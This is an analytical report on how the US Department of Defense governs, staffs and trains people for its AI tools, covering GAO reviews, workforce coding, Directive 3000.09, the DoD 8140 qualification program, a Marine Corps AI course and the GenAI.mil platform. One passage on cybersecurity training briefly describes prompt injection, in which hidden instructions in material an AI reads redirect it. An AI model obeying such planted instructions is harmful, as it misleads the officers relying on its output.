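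The council still had no charter in October 2026, when GAO recommended one. The U.S. Department of Defense had directed the council to "formalize its role through a charter" more than four years earlier, in the Pathway, which the council itself prepared. In the same document, the department made the council a permanent working group under a governing body of four-star rank.

The department wanted component leads to report their progress and obstacles to the council, which could pass serious obstacles upward. Suppose the Army's lead found that no course for planners had room for the new curriculum. The council would be the obvious place to ask how the Air Force had solved the same problem, or to request pressure from above. But the council did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, so during that time the lead would have had to seek that help privately.

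ExecutiveGov says that if the council lapsed again, the department might be slow to resolve problems such as components interpreting the Responsible AI guidance differently. On training, one service could accept a vendor's manual as enough while another requires a supervised exercise, without either breaking a rule.

The CDAO's explanation that other work came first deserves some weight. That work included the guidance on generative AI and government-wide resources on AI risk. A staff officer who had just been given a chatbot may have gained more from good guidance on generative AI than from several council meetings. If the division was as short of people then as it was in February 2026, it may have had to choose between that work and the council. Still, four components missed the council, and running a quarterly meeting is not a large job for a department this size.

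### What officials reported about ten projects

GAO selected one AI use case from each of ten components and surveyed an official about each. It collected the answers between June and August 2025, mostly before the council resumed its meetings. A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI, so a large program may include more than one. Maven, for example, finds and identifies objects in imagery and video for several military commands.

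The ten cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of steps with little direction. KJZZ describes others that process surveillance or improve tactical decision-making. These closely resemble the planning officer's tool. The ten make up less than 3 percent of the department's reported use cases, and nobody can generalize from them to the rest.

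The respondents were officials involved in building the systems, so they were describing their own projects. An analyst who had to act on the output might have answered differently.

Most respondents reported at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov. This is favorable, but it is weak evidence that users are being trained. The tenet on warfighter trust covers both testing and training, so an official whose team had drafted a test plan could truthfully report a first step even with no training course planned.

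Four of the ten answered that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. In defense acquisition, "requirements" usually means the formal statement of what a system must be able to do, which developers build to and testers test against. For example, if a planning tool's requirements include a warning whenever a loss estimate rests on old data, an engineer has to design the warning and a tester has to check that planners notice it. Otherwise, planners get the warning only if an engineer thinks to add it.

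The Pathway includes tasks that might have helped these four teams. The CDAO was to create a repository of AI requirements that projects could reuse, and the acquisition office was to write guidance on putting Responsible AI into contracts. These tasks may have been among the 29 unfinished ones, or the results may not have reached the teams. Alissa Czyz of GAO also told NPR that some of the projects were in early stages, so the teams may not yet have had settled requirements to align. Their answers are not evidence of violations, since the tenets are not rules.

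Under line 2.2.3, program offices were to receive guidance on monitoring AI systems after fielding and on setting up ways for operators to report changes in how a system performs. Three years later, three of the ten people answering GAO for their projects did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. In an early project the plan may not exist yet, but the answer is still worrying. Monitoring is much easier when a team builds the logs in from the start, and without monitoring a headquarters has little chance of noticing that its planners have stopped correcting the tool.

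Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment. NPR presents this as a reason for concern, but it could equally be a sign of care, because a team that looks for risks ought to find some. It would help to know whether the other four had looked and found nothing, or had not looked.

The answers that KJZZ, Military Times and ExecutiveGov report do not cover training for users, and these accounts do not establish whether GAO asked about it. Neither that omission nor the fact that most of the teams were working on the tenets shows whether the ten projects required training. To find out for each project, an auditor would have to ask who must complete training before using the system and which order requires it.

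### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026, after GAO had collected these answers, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum setting out a new AI strategy for the department. The strategy puts speed first and, according to GAO, sets new timelines for AI development and calls for the department to become an "AI first" force on a wartime footing.

The new strategy also redefines Responsible AI, a term the department had used for putting its AI Ethical Principles into practice. Under the strategy, Responsible AI involves using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are the conditions AI companies place on what customers may do with their models. The strategy also makes model objectivity a primary criterion in procurement.

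These additions concern suppliers and models, not the person who reads the output, and they leave in place the principle that personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care. GAO still treats the Pathway as the document that assigns responsibilities. But "Responsible AI" now refers to two rather different ideas, which could make an auditor's work harder. Asked whether a tool meets the department's standard for Responsible AI, a program manager could point to a license with no restrictions on lawful use. That answer would fit the new strategy but would not show whether planners understood the tool.

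The strategy does instruct the department to use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission, which might help users. A command could do this by comparing the plans of officers with and without a planning tool, or by measuring how many minutes the tool saves. An officer who approves every draft without reading it would score well on the second measure.

Hegseth defended the emphasis on speed in a speech at SpaceX in January. He complained that the department ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and argued that, in a race over military AI, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". If he is right about the race, the department loses valuable time whenever a council meets to discuss guidance or an officer spends a week on a course instead of on the job.

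GAO argues that responsibility and speed don't conflict, because responsible development lets warfighters adopt AI quickly and with confidence. The department had made the same argument in the Pathway, which described Responsible AI as a way to move faster by removing hesitancy. This makes sense, because an officer who doesn't know when a tool fails may refuse to use it, or may use it until the first bad failure and then stop. But the evidence in the accounts of GAO's review is mostly officials' opinion. Six of the ten components said that sharing resources and best practices would help them incorporate the tenets. That supports better coordination, but it doesn't show that any project reached its users sooner because of Responsible AI.

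Training users also differs from most of what the CDAO's Responsible AI staff do. Even if Hegseth is right that committees delay development, a short mandatory course need not, because users can take it while engineers finish the tool. The course would delay access only for officers who haven't taken it, because a commander would have to keep them from logging in.

### What GAO recommended

GAO's two recommendations concern the council's charter and the Responsible AI Division's staffing. The charter should cover the components as well as the division. GAO warned that without a charter the council was "at risk of lapsing again".

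The department's agreement with GAO on staffing is hard to reconcile with what CDAO officials had told GAO about leaving posts vacant. GAO recommended that the department act to meet the division's needs, which it might try to do by borrowing staff or by deciding that the division needs fewer than ten people. NPR asked when the department would make the changes and got no response.

Neither recommendation requires anything of users or their commanders, but a charter could still affect them, depending on what the CDAO puts in it. If it requires component leads to report every quarter on the training lines, the council will quickly learn which components have done nothing. A charter that only sets meeting dates would allow the leads to meet for years without discussing planners.

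GAO also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out the two older recommendations that remain open, one on roles in AI collaboration and the other on identifying the AI workforce. Appealing to Congress is about the strongest step GAO can take when the department agrees to a recommendation, wholly or in part, and then does not finish it.

On September 21, three weeks before GAO published its review, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they had growing concern about agencies putting faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, Military Times reports. Reed has also called for Congress to set clearer guardrails for military AI. If Congress takes up GAO's request, the workforce recommendation would help users more, because the department cannot order people to train on AI tools until it can identify those people.

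## Who counts as an AI user in the US defense workforce

The workforce recommendation that GAO raised with Congress in October 2026 comes from its December 2023 review. In that review, GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce. It is unclear whether "AI workforce" includes a staff officer who only reads a draft plan produced by an AI tool. If it does not, the department could carry out the whole recommendation and still have no list of users to train.

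### How the department identifies a workforce

The department distinguishes between defining a workforce and identifying it. Officials define a workforce by describing it precisely enough to determine who belongs to it. They identify it by entering codes in personnel and manpower databases so that a clerk can find the relevant positions or people.

According to GAO, the department mostly codes civilians by occupational series, which are numbered categories of similar work maintained by the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Data science is 1560 and computer science is 1550. Each military service has its own codes for a service member's main occupation. Less often, the department codes people by work role, which describes the work they do regardless of job title or occupation. An infantry officer and a civilian statistician could hold the same role.

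Work roles therefore suit users of AI decision support, who come from many occupations. The department already codes its cyber workforce by work role, but it has no role for people who act on AI-drafted plans. If it created one, it could attach the role's code to the 40 positions in a planning cell, record who filled them, and set the qualifications for the role. An officer who arrived in June would be listed as still needing the required course, and in September the headquarters could report that 31 of the 40 had passed.

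Congress can also write the definition itself, as it did in 1990 when it passed a law that formally defined the department's acquisition workforce and directed the department to identify the positions in it. It has been less specific about AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2022 gave personnel officials responsibilities for defining AI workforce roles and developing qualification and training programs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). These duties are in a section on recruiting and managing "digital talent", which GAO says includes positions in, or related to, AI. "Related to" could cover a planner who uses an AI tool, but in a law about recruiting talent it more naturally refers to people hired for their technical skills.

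### Five work roles and the staff officer

In September 2022 the department added five AI work roles to its Cyber Workforce Framework, the catalog of work roles that it had built for cyber personnel. GAO gives a definition for each, and none of them fits the staff officer:

| Work role and code | What the person does | The staff officer |
|---|---|---|
| AI/Machine Learning Specialist (623) | Designs, develops and modifies AI tools | Uses the tool as delivered |
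| AI Test and Evaluation Specialist (672) | Tests whether AI tools are robust, secure and trustworthy, and reports to leaders | Judges one draft plan at a time, not the tool |
| AI Risk and Ethics Specialist (733) | Educates people involved in developing AI, and assesses its technical and social risks | Had no part in developing the tool |
| AI Adoption Specialist (753) | Supports the users of AI tools | Is one of the users this specialist supports |
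| AI Innovation Leader (902) | Builds the organization's AI plan and leads policy, including on how people may use AI | Follows the policy |

The adoption specialist comes closest because the definition mentions users, but only as the people the specialist helps. If an adoption specialist at a headquarters showed 40 planners where the tool's loss estimates go wrong, the code would identify the specialist but not the planners. The risk and ethics specialist has a duty to educate people, but only those involved in developing AI.

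A senior commander who decides how a headquarters may use AI could arguably count as an innovation leader because of that role in making policy. That reasoning wouldn't apply when the same commander approves a plan.

The gap may exist because the department consulted AI experts when it wrote the roles, and such experts are good at describing their own work. Its chief information officer's staff ran eight focus groups with officials from 14 organizations, all of whom the department had designated as experts on AI and data. The department then surveyed participants twice, and two cyber workforce bodies reviewed and approved the results. The specialist role alone has 21 tasks and 50 statements of knowledge, skill and ability, including skill in creating machine learning models. A planner needs perhaps three or four of the 50, such as knowing how AI works in operation, and would not meet the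 rest.

### Users in the 2020 education strategy

The department had taken a wider view in its 2020 AI Education Strategy, which divided its entire workforce into six "archetypes", or groups with similar needs for AI education: Lead AI, Drive AI, Create AI, Embed AI, Facilitate AI and Employ AI. The staff officer belongs to the Employ AI group, whose members use AI tools in their work without building or maintaining them.

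Some of the archetypes in the 2020 strategy resemble the work roles defined in 2022. People who create AI tools are similar to the machine learning specialist, and people who run AI systems to support users are close to the adoption specialist. Senior leaders who change policy and culture correspond roughly to the innovation leader. The Employ AI archetype, which covers users, has no counterpart among the five roles. The department therefore recognized users as a group with its own educational needs in 2020 but did not give them a role in 2022.

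In its 2020 strategy, the Department of Defense also put other groups ahead of users. It wrote that its workforce was too large to teach everyone at once, and that new money would go to senior leaders and to the teams of product managers and developers who deliver AI. The first pilot, in October 2020, was for 84 people who worked on acquisition and requirements. This order was sensible when the department had few tools for planners, but it is harder to defend now that the department is putting AI tools for targeting and battle management into headquarters.

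According to GAO, the department used the archetypes as an analytical framework for deciding what to teach first and how to manage the cost. They were never a way to identify individuals, so an officer's personnel record would not show "Employ AI", and a commander could not ask for a list of everyone in that group.

To change this, *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, from Georgetown's CSET, recommended that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center take over some outdated two-digit function codes for the archetypes. The department had already assigned such a code to every billet, or position, so it would not have needed a new field in its databases. The study also called for targeted training for groups from operators to senior leaders.

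This proposal would clearly have identified users better than the five work roles do, since it could have put an Employ AI code on every post in a planning cell. But a two-digit code can't show which tool an officer uses or how much depends on its output, and a logistics clerk with a scheduling assistant would have had the same code as a targeting officer. Someone would also have had to review a huge number of positions and keep the codes current as tools spread. The remaining work that the CDAO described to GAO includes only the codes for the five work roles.

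### What GAO examined

GAO conducted its review from January 2022 to December 2023, under a provision in a House Armed Services Committee report. It compared the Defense Department's steps with the department's own strategies and regulations, and interviewed officials from the five military services and six other organizations. Three of the six do or sponsor research: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Army Research Laboratory and an Air Force partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The others were the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Air Force's intelligence element.

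GAO picked these six partly because AI was important to them and they had a good reputation for using it. It does not generalize from them to the whole department. They are good places to ask about hiring machine learning engineers, but GAO's list of interviewed organizations includes no combatant command. Combatant commands are the headquarters that run military operations, and many planning officers work in them.

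In September 2021 the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center interviewed people from 16 defense organizations. Eleven of the organizations gave the lack of a definition as a reason for not having started an AI workforce strategy. This is the closest GAO comes to showing that the missing definition delayed planning, although an organization with other priorities might also use it as an excuse.

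The center then surveyed civilians who had identified themselves as doing AI work, and 93 of 110 replied. More than a quarter were operations researchers, and smaller groups included computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The department does not treat the results as authoritative. The survey has a more basic limitation for finding AI users, because it included only people who considered their work AI work. A planner who regards the tool as ordinary software would not have volunteered, and the survey covered no uniformed personnel.

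For this analysis, the center's working definition of AI talent was people able to do work that would "advance, maintain, and/or execute" AI capabilities. One could argue that a planner "executes" an AI capability by asking it for a course of action. The department never formally adopted the definition, so nobody had to decide whether such planners counted as AI talent.

Some organizations had found ways to locate their own AI specialists. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, managers could search personnel records for words describing AI skills. The Army Research Laboratory tracked three competencies that covered most of its AI staff. The Air Force created six "special experience identifiers", markers in the personnel system for enlisted members with AI experience or training. A service can also attach such markers to positions that require particular training, so it could in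 principle use one for a planning post. As GAO describes them, though, the Air Force's six do not apply to officers.

### Steps without an owner

CDAO officials told GAO that five pieces of work remained before the department could fully define and identify its AI workforce:

- load the work role codes into the workforce databases, which could already accept them
- hold focus groups to decide which tasks and skills in each role are essential
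- give the CDAO a vote on the board that approves work roles
- update the department's directive and manual on the cyber workforce
- develop a qualification program for the five roles

The CDAO had listed offices that might do each of these tasks, including the chief information officer and the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, but had not assigned the tasks to any of them. Its officials had briefed the likely offices at meetings in 2022 and early 2023. After a briefing, an office knows that work may be coming but can reasonably wait until somebody assigns it. Only one task, updating the guidance, had an estimated completion date, January 2025.

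GAO pointed out that the CDAO already had the authority to assign the work and set a timeline. Since February 2022 the CDAO had been one of the department's principal staff assistants, who can assign responsibilities to the heads of components.

CDAO officials said they were waiting so they could match the department's definition to OPM's work on AI jobs. A 2020 law had required OPM to create an occupational series for AI, or update an existing one, by June 2022. OPM found that people in many occupations did AI work and decided to write guidance on classifying such jobs instead of creating a new series.

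GAO answered that the department could start anyway, because OPM expected to finish its guidance in the summer of 2023, well before the department could finish its own work. OPM missed that date, and its guidance was still awaiting approval when GAO published. The delay makes GAO's prediction look optimistic, but it also strengthens the case against waiting, since database managers did not need the guidance to begin loading five codes the department had approved a year earlier.

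OPM found that people who build and test AI work in too many occupations for one occupational series to cover. People who only use AI must be spread even more widely, so searching by occupation is unlikely to identify them.

### Plans that used different words

GAO also compared the department's civilian workforce plan, the Human Capital Operating Plan, with the strategic and performance plans it is meant to support. The performance plan listed AI "expertise and literacy" as a major management challenge. Both users and engineers need AI literacy, so this was one of the few items in these plans that might have reached the planning cell. The Human Capital Operating Plan mentioned neither this challenge nor the goal of adopting AI faster.

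The plans also used different terms. The strategic and performance plans referred to "critical technology areas", which include AI. The Human Capital Operating Plan used "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for groups that include AI personnel, but the department had no standard definition of its innovation workforce or its digital workforce. GAO was concerned that the services would copy these terms into their own plans. If the Army and the Navy each reported a 20 percent shortage in the "innovation workforce", the figures might not be comparable, because the Army might be counting only data scientists while the Navy counted everyone who had attended a course on new technology.

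Even a consistent Human Capital Operating Plan would have had a limited effect on military users because it covers civilians. A requirement for uniformed staff officers would have to come from another document.

### The department's objection

GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining work and, separately, set a timeline for it. It also recommended that the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness bring the Human Capital Operating Plan into line with the other two plans. The department partially concurred with all three but argued that GAO had conflated two ways the department defines and identifies workforces, by work role and by occupational series (Defense One, 2023). It also said that GAO had the order of the work wrong.

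The department can create a work role by itself and assign its code to a person in any occupation, but OPM controls the occupational series, which apply to civilians. An auditor who confused the two might criticize the department for failing to do something only OPM could do.

GAO replied that it had based its analysis on guidance from OPM and the department, and that the department had not explained where the confusion lay in its letter or technical comments. On the evidence GAO published, GAO's position is stronger. The department's objection also weakens the CDAO's reason for waiting, because if work roles are separate from occupational series, OPM's slow progress on a series was a weak reason to put off work on the roles.

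GAO did make one change that matters for users, removing "determining the scope of the AI workforce" from its recommendations on responsibility and timing. The draft had listed this as an example of the work to be done. The department proposed a version that replaced it with other examples, such as setting qualifications for the work roles. GAO then left all examples out of the final recommendations to give the department flexibility in deciding what remained to be done.

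Determining the scope would have required the department to decide whether the AI workforce includes only specialists or also the people who use their products. Since the change, that decision has been optional. If the department loaded five codes, assigned every remaining task and published a schedule, GAO would have good grounds for closing both recommendations, even if no one had considered the planners.

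### Progress since 2023

In its corrective plan of August 2024, the department now fully agreed with the recommendation on responsibility. It promised guidance to establish chief digital and AI officers in the components to help identify the AI workforce, and said each component would name a manager for its data, analytics and AI community. According to GAO, these managers are to support planning for civilian occupations. The department estimated that it would finish by the end of March 2027, more than three years after the recommendation.

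This estimate is odd given the September 2026 target for coding the work roles, because the department would finish the coding six months before it completed its work on assigning responsibility. There may be a practical explanation, such as the time needed to issue guidance, but GAO's summary does not give one.

The recommendation on consistent plans has seen the most progress, and GAO lists it as partially addressed. The department's Human Capital Operating Plan for fiscal 2024 and 2025 included pilot programs for hiring AI talent, with measures such as the time it takes to fill a post. GAO accepted that the pilots respond to the challenge of AI expertise and literacy. However, they would do so mostly by bringing in experts, and hiring data scientists faster does little for the AI literacy of officers already in planning cells. The plan also continued to use both "innovation workforce"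 and "digital talent", although a September 2023 department memorandum had called for common terms.

In August 2026 GAO still listed the recommendations on responsibility and timing as open, with no update from the department since the corrective plan. GAO evidently did not consider the matter settled, because it made its request to Congress about two weeks after the end-of-September target for coding the roles. The codes may nevertheless be in the databases, since GAO also keeps a recommendation open when an agency has acted but sent no evidence. An auditor could check by asking each service how many positions carry the code 753, for example, and who fills them.

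### Specialists, users or both

GAO's finding is firmest for specialists, the people who build, test, assess, support or lead AI work. GAO measured the department's progress in identifying this group, which covers five roles, and found the work incomplete, with nobody responsible for finishing it and no deadline.

GAO's review contains no equivalent finding about users. The background section cites GAO's 2021 framework on AI accountability, which includes "individuals using the AI system" in the broader community around a system, separate from the technical staff. The definitions of the five roles plainly omit users, but GAO did not check whether the department had identified them or report their omission as a deficiency. GAO says the department cannot yet answer several questions, including who should belong to the AI workforce, so the department could still decide to include users.

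The department could also find many AI users without settling the definition. Most software requires an account, so a planning tool's administrator can list everyone who has one. A commander could require those people to train before their next login, without a work role or help from OPM. The list would miss people who act on the output without opening the tool, such as a general who approves a plan from a briefing slide. A code attached to their positions could include them if the department first wrote a role for people who rely on AI output.

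## Training and qualification required before using AI tools

A commander who required planners to train before their next login would be setting a local rule. The department and the services already have wider training rules for people who operate autonomous weapons, people in positions coded for cyber, data or AI work, and all Marines. The stricter rules are less likely to cover a staff officer who uses a planning tool.

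### Operators of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 ties training to human judgment more closely than the AI Ethical Principles do. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense gives these duties to named officials:

| Clause | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Set policy for training individuals, units and staffs on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
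| 2.9.b(7) | Military departments, Special Operations Command, defense agencies | Certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force |
| 2.9.b(8) | Military departments, Special Operations Command, defense agencies | Set up and periodically review training, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do |
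| 2.12.a | Combatant commanders | Use the weapons in a manner consistent with operator training |
| 4.1.d(1) | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Before fielding, verify a demonstration that training, interfaces and doctrine let people exercise appropriate judgment |
| 4.1.d(4) | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Before fielding, verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it |

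Clause 2.9.b(7) is the most useful to an auditor. If the Army fielded a battery whose software chose its own targets, someone would have to certify the crew's training. An auditor could compare the certificates with the crew roster and write a finding if, for example, six of the 30 operators had none. Because the clause is part of a standing directive, the Army could not reply that it had only stated an intention.

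The directive requires the services to certify that operators "have been trained", but it sets no test or passing score, so it is only partly a qualification requirement. A service can add its own test or passing score. The services must also train commanders to understand the weapon, but they do not have to certify them individually.

The checks before fielding cover fewer weapons, since they apply only to autonomous systems that need senior approval. They leave out semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defenses, such as those protecting a base from a missile salvo. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. That waiver does not cover the certification duty in clause 2.9.b(7), so the crew of a weapon rushed into service should still have certificates.

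None of these clauses covers a planning tool, because it is not a weapon system. The directive also defines an operator as someone "who operates a platform or weapon system". An analyst at a headquarters who uses AI to pick target candidates and then sends them to the battery probably doesn't meet that definition, even though the battery's crew does. Clause 2.4 mentions staffs, so a planning cell might receive training on a weapon it expects to use, but that training wouldn't cover the software that drafts its plans.

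Congress has considered extending the policy. Section 1513 of the May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the department to update its rules for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. Those rules would clearly cover targeting software and very likely the planning tool. The committee's summary lists approval, oversight, testing, human involvement, auditability and operational use among the subjects the new rules must cover. It doesn't list training, though rules on human involvement could easily include some.

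The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would instead write the review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with standards for human judgment and requirements for testing. Both texts were committee proposals in mid-2026. In June, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by early September, and that update could change the training clauses sooner.

### Positions coded for cyber, data and AI work

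The Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023), known as DoD Manual 8140.03, contains a full qualification requirement. It covers service members and civilians in any position with a code from the department's cyber workforce framework, and it obliges them to be "fully qualified" for that work role. Contractors who do the same work must qualify too. The program has three parts:

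1. Foundational qualification. The person shows the necessary knowledge through education, training or a professional certification. Any one of these is enough, and within limits experience can substitute for them.
2. Residential qualification. The person shows on the job that they can do the work in that organization.
3. Continuing professional development. The person keeps learning after qualifying.

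According to *8140.03 Implementation*, an unofficial guide to the manual, people have nine months from their assignment to complete the foundational part and 12 months to complete the residential part. Anyone who misses these deadlines without a waiver must stop doing the work. An AI test specialist who arrived at a test center in January would have until October to prove the knowledge and until the following January to prove the skill, and the rule would not bar them from the work in the meantime.

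This program would be unusually easy to audit. Each work role is supposed to have a matrix showing what counts as qualification at each level of proficiency. The services must have units report the readiness of their cyber workforce in the department's main readiness system, and the manual provides for compliance reviews. A component may require more than the baseline, such as two kinds of foundational qualification instead of one, but it may not waive it.

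These requirements don't apply to a user whose position has no code. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Management* says the 11 data and AI roles added in September 2022 cover people who "drive and support" such capabilities. That wording leaves out the planning officer, as do the definitions of the five AI roles among the 11. A colleague in the same cell might hold a code for defending networks and have to qualify for that job, but the qualification would have no bearing on whether the colleague can spot a bad loss estimate.

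Newer software makes this boundary harder to defend. On GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, users can build AI agents with little or no coding. AI and machine learning specialists, who design and modify AI tools, have to qualify. But the manual applies to positions that require such work, not to everyone who does some of it. So a logistics officer could build an agent without having to qualify in anything, then share it with 20 colleagues who come to rely on its fuel estimates.

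Even the qualification program for AI specialists may still be unfinished. GAO found in December 2023 that it had no owner. According to *DoD 8140 Supplemental Guidance*, the DoD chief information officer has since issued version 2.1 of the policy on foundational qualification, effective September 19, 2025. The new version shows that the wider program is active, but not whether every AI specialist now has a standard to meet.

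### Cybersecurity training for the whole department

Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025) requires the department to revise its mandatory cybersecurity training for service members and civilian employees by December 18, 2026, to include the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of using AI. The section is a single sentence and does not specify how long the new material should be, what else it should teach, or whether anyone should test it.

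Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a department-wide AI security policy by mid-June 2026, including training requirements that prepare the workforce to find and reduce vulnerabilities specific to AI. The threats it lists include data leaks, tampering with models and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI tool reads. The act also ordered the Secretary to review the department's AI security practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026.

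This training reaches the staff officer, since nearly everyone in the department takes the cybersecurity course. It is also slightly relevant to judging outputs, because an officer who has heard of prompt injection might look twice at a summary of a foreign document that leaves out the most awkward paragraph. But most bad drafts will not result from an attack. Old map data or a false figure from the model may lead a tool to route a tank battalion over a bridge that cannot carry its weight, and a cybersecurity lesson wouldn't prepare the officer to check for that. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* also describes the training provision as a way to strengthen cybersecurity skills.

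A practical reason to add AI material to an existing course is that the department has been trying to cut mandatory training. The Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), a memorandum of September 30, removed Privacy Act training from the list of topics that all service members must cover and required officials to consolidate others. A new annual course on AI would have conflicted with that effort, while a new segment in the cybersecurity course adds a few minutes and no new deadline. The drawback is that whoever is responsible for the cybersecurity course will teach AI as a security problem.

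### The Marine Corps makes a course compulsory

The Marine Corps, for example, moved from offering AI training to requiring it. Its *Available Artificial Intelligence and Data Management Training Solutions* (2025), a message of June 12, told Marines and civilians about courses they could take. Eleven months later, its *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) ordered every active-duty and reserve Marine, officer or enlisted, to finish an online course of about 45 minutes by December 31, 2026. Civilians are only "highly encouraged" to take it.

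Marines have to take the course only once. Those who join later have 12 months after their entry-level training to complete it. The personnel system records each completion, and the unit can see it in the Marine's basic training record. An inspector visiting a battalion in January 2027 could therefore quickly find out how many of its Marines had complied.

It is less certain what Marines will have learned. The order describes the course as a foundation in AI concepts, practical applications and ways that AI can support decisions, with an emphasis on awareness instead of technical expertise. Major Hector Infante, a spokesman for the Corps' training command, said in Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026) that the course also covers "responsible use considerations", through interview-style segments with experts. That could include advice on checking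 an answer before acting on it. Neither the order nor Infante's description mentions a test or how to recognize a wrong output.

The order also sets out a "desired end state" in which Marines feel an "intrinsic motivation" to keep up "risk-informed experimentation" with AI tools and so work faster. "Risk-informed" leaves room for caution, but a Marine would meet more of this goal by finishing the course eager to use AI for everything than by getting better at spotting errors without wanting to experiment.

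The course isn't a condition for using AI either. The Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its official chatbot in January, according to Marine Corps Times, so a Marine could use the platform for 11 months before the deadline. The lessons link to GenAI.mil for practice, and students on personal devices can do the exercises with commercial tools. Practice is a sensible way to teach software, but it means the Corps expects students to have access already.

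The order sets out plans for intermediate and advanced courses in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but does not specify whether anyone will have to take them. A planner would benefit much more from an advanced course on checking AI-drafted plans than from the basic course.

The Marine order covers only the Marine Corps, which would have about 208,000 active and selected reserve members under the Senate Armed Services Committee's proposal for fiscal 2027. Even if all of them completed the course and used GenAI.mil, they would make up roughly one in eight of the platform's users. Orders in the Army, Navy, Air Force or Space Force could considerably raise the share of users who have completed training.

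### GenAI.mil

Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in a memorandum of December 9, 2025. The platform started with Google's Gemini and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that it can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and that it was available immediately. Anyone with a common access card, the department's standard identity card, had access, according to *Hegseth Encourages DOD Personnel to Use AI* (Association of Defense Communities, 2025). Cardholders included civilian employees and contractors as well as service members.

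The department's launch announcement for the platform, issued under the name Department of War, promised all employees free training sessions designed to "build confidence in using AI". The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes live and on-demand training for each product as "available". Neither source mentions a course that people had to finish before logging in. Some users may still have faced other conditions, such as a user agreement on the login page or a rule set by their own command.

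Hegseth was much firmer about use than about training. He wrote that he expected every member of the department to "log in, learn it" and build the tools into their work immediately. "Learn it" didn't specify any training to complete, so a major who spent ten minutes asking Gemini to rewrite an email could reasonably claim to have done what he asked. Lessons were available but optional.

The numbers that officials report reflect the same priority. GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users in April 2026, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. On July 2, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. MeriTalk reported 1.5 million after an event on July 14, probably from an older count. Any of these figures is remarkable for a platform less than eight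 months old in a department of more than three million people.

These totals do not come with a figure for completed training. A count of people who attended the free sessions would help, but it would not show how many users had training. If 400,000 people took a session, some may never have returned to the platform, and others may have watched the same video twice. The department would have to match the names in the training records with those on the accounts. For a planning cell, it would then have to work out which account holders prepare plans.

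The people promoting the platform see training mostly as a way to get more people to use it. Major Christopher Clark, who leads AI work for the Marine Corps, told the July event that "training is really the key" because it drives adoption. He said that some Marines jump in while others are very hesitant, and that he wants them to feel comfortable with how the technology works and see how it applies to their own jobs. This is a sensible aim, and knowing how a tool works can help people judge it. But a class meant to reassure nervous users can easily make confident users overconfident, so officers who already trust every draft need to see examples of drafts that were wrong.

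### What auditors have examined

GAO's finding about the missing qualification program concerns AI specialists, not the users of GenAI.mil. The DoD IG's 2020 and 2024 reviews and GAO's 2022 and 2023 reviews all ended before the platform existed. GAO published its latest review after the platform launched, but surveyed the review's ten projects before the launch.

Those reviews may not be the only relevant audits. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own audit organizations, and any of them could have looked at AI courses as part of a wider check on training.

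Directive 3000.09 requires training for weapon operators, and the Marine order requires it for Marines, but neither document shows compliance. The directive does not give the number of operators who have certificates, and the Marines' deadline is the end of December 2026.

A useful audit of GenAI.mil could be fairly small. Auditors might choose five headquarters, ask for the list of account holders in each planning cell, and look up what training each person had completed. They would also ask each commander for any order requiring training before use. If two of the five had such an order, the auditors could compare them with the other three to see whether the order affected who was trained.

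### How much training to require

One argument for light requirements is that most people use the platform for routine office work. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, told MeriTalk that the department had succeeded with AI agents by using them on "paperwork-type pain points" and not at "the pointy end of the spear". Hegseth's memorandum suggested similar tasks, such as writing documents and doing research. A clerk who asks for a shorter version of a leave policy doesn't need a qualification, because they can check and correct the result. The platform is also limited to unclassified material, which keeps most war plans off it.

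Speed is another reason. If 1.7 million users each took a 45-minute course, they would spend about 1.3 million working hours on it, and many would learn little that applied to their jobs. The products also change quickly. GenAI.mil added two major chatbots within months of its launch, with more models planned, and the House subcommittee's draft would create a framework for deploying new ones faster. Under a program like 8140, which allows a year to qualify, an officer might qualify on a model that the department had already replaced.

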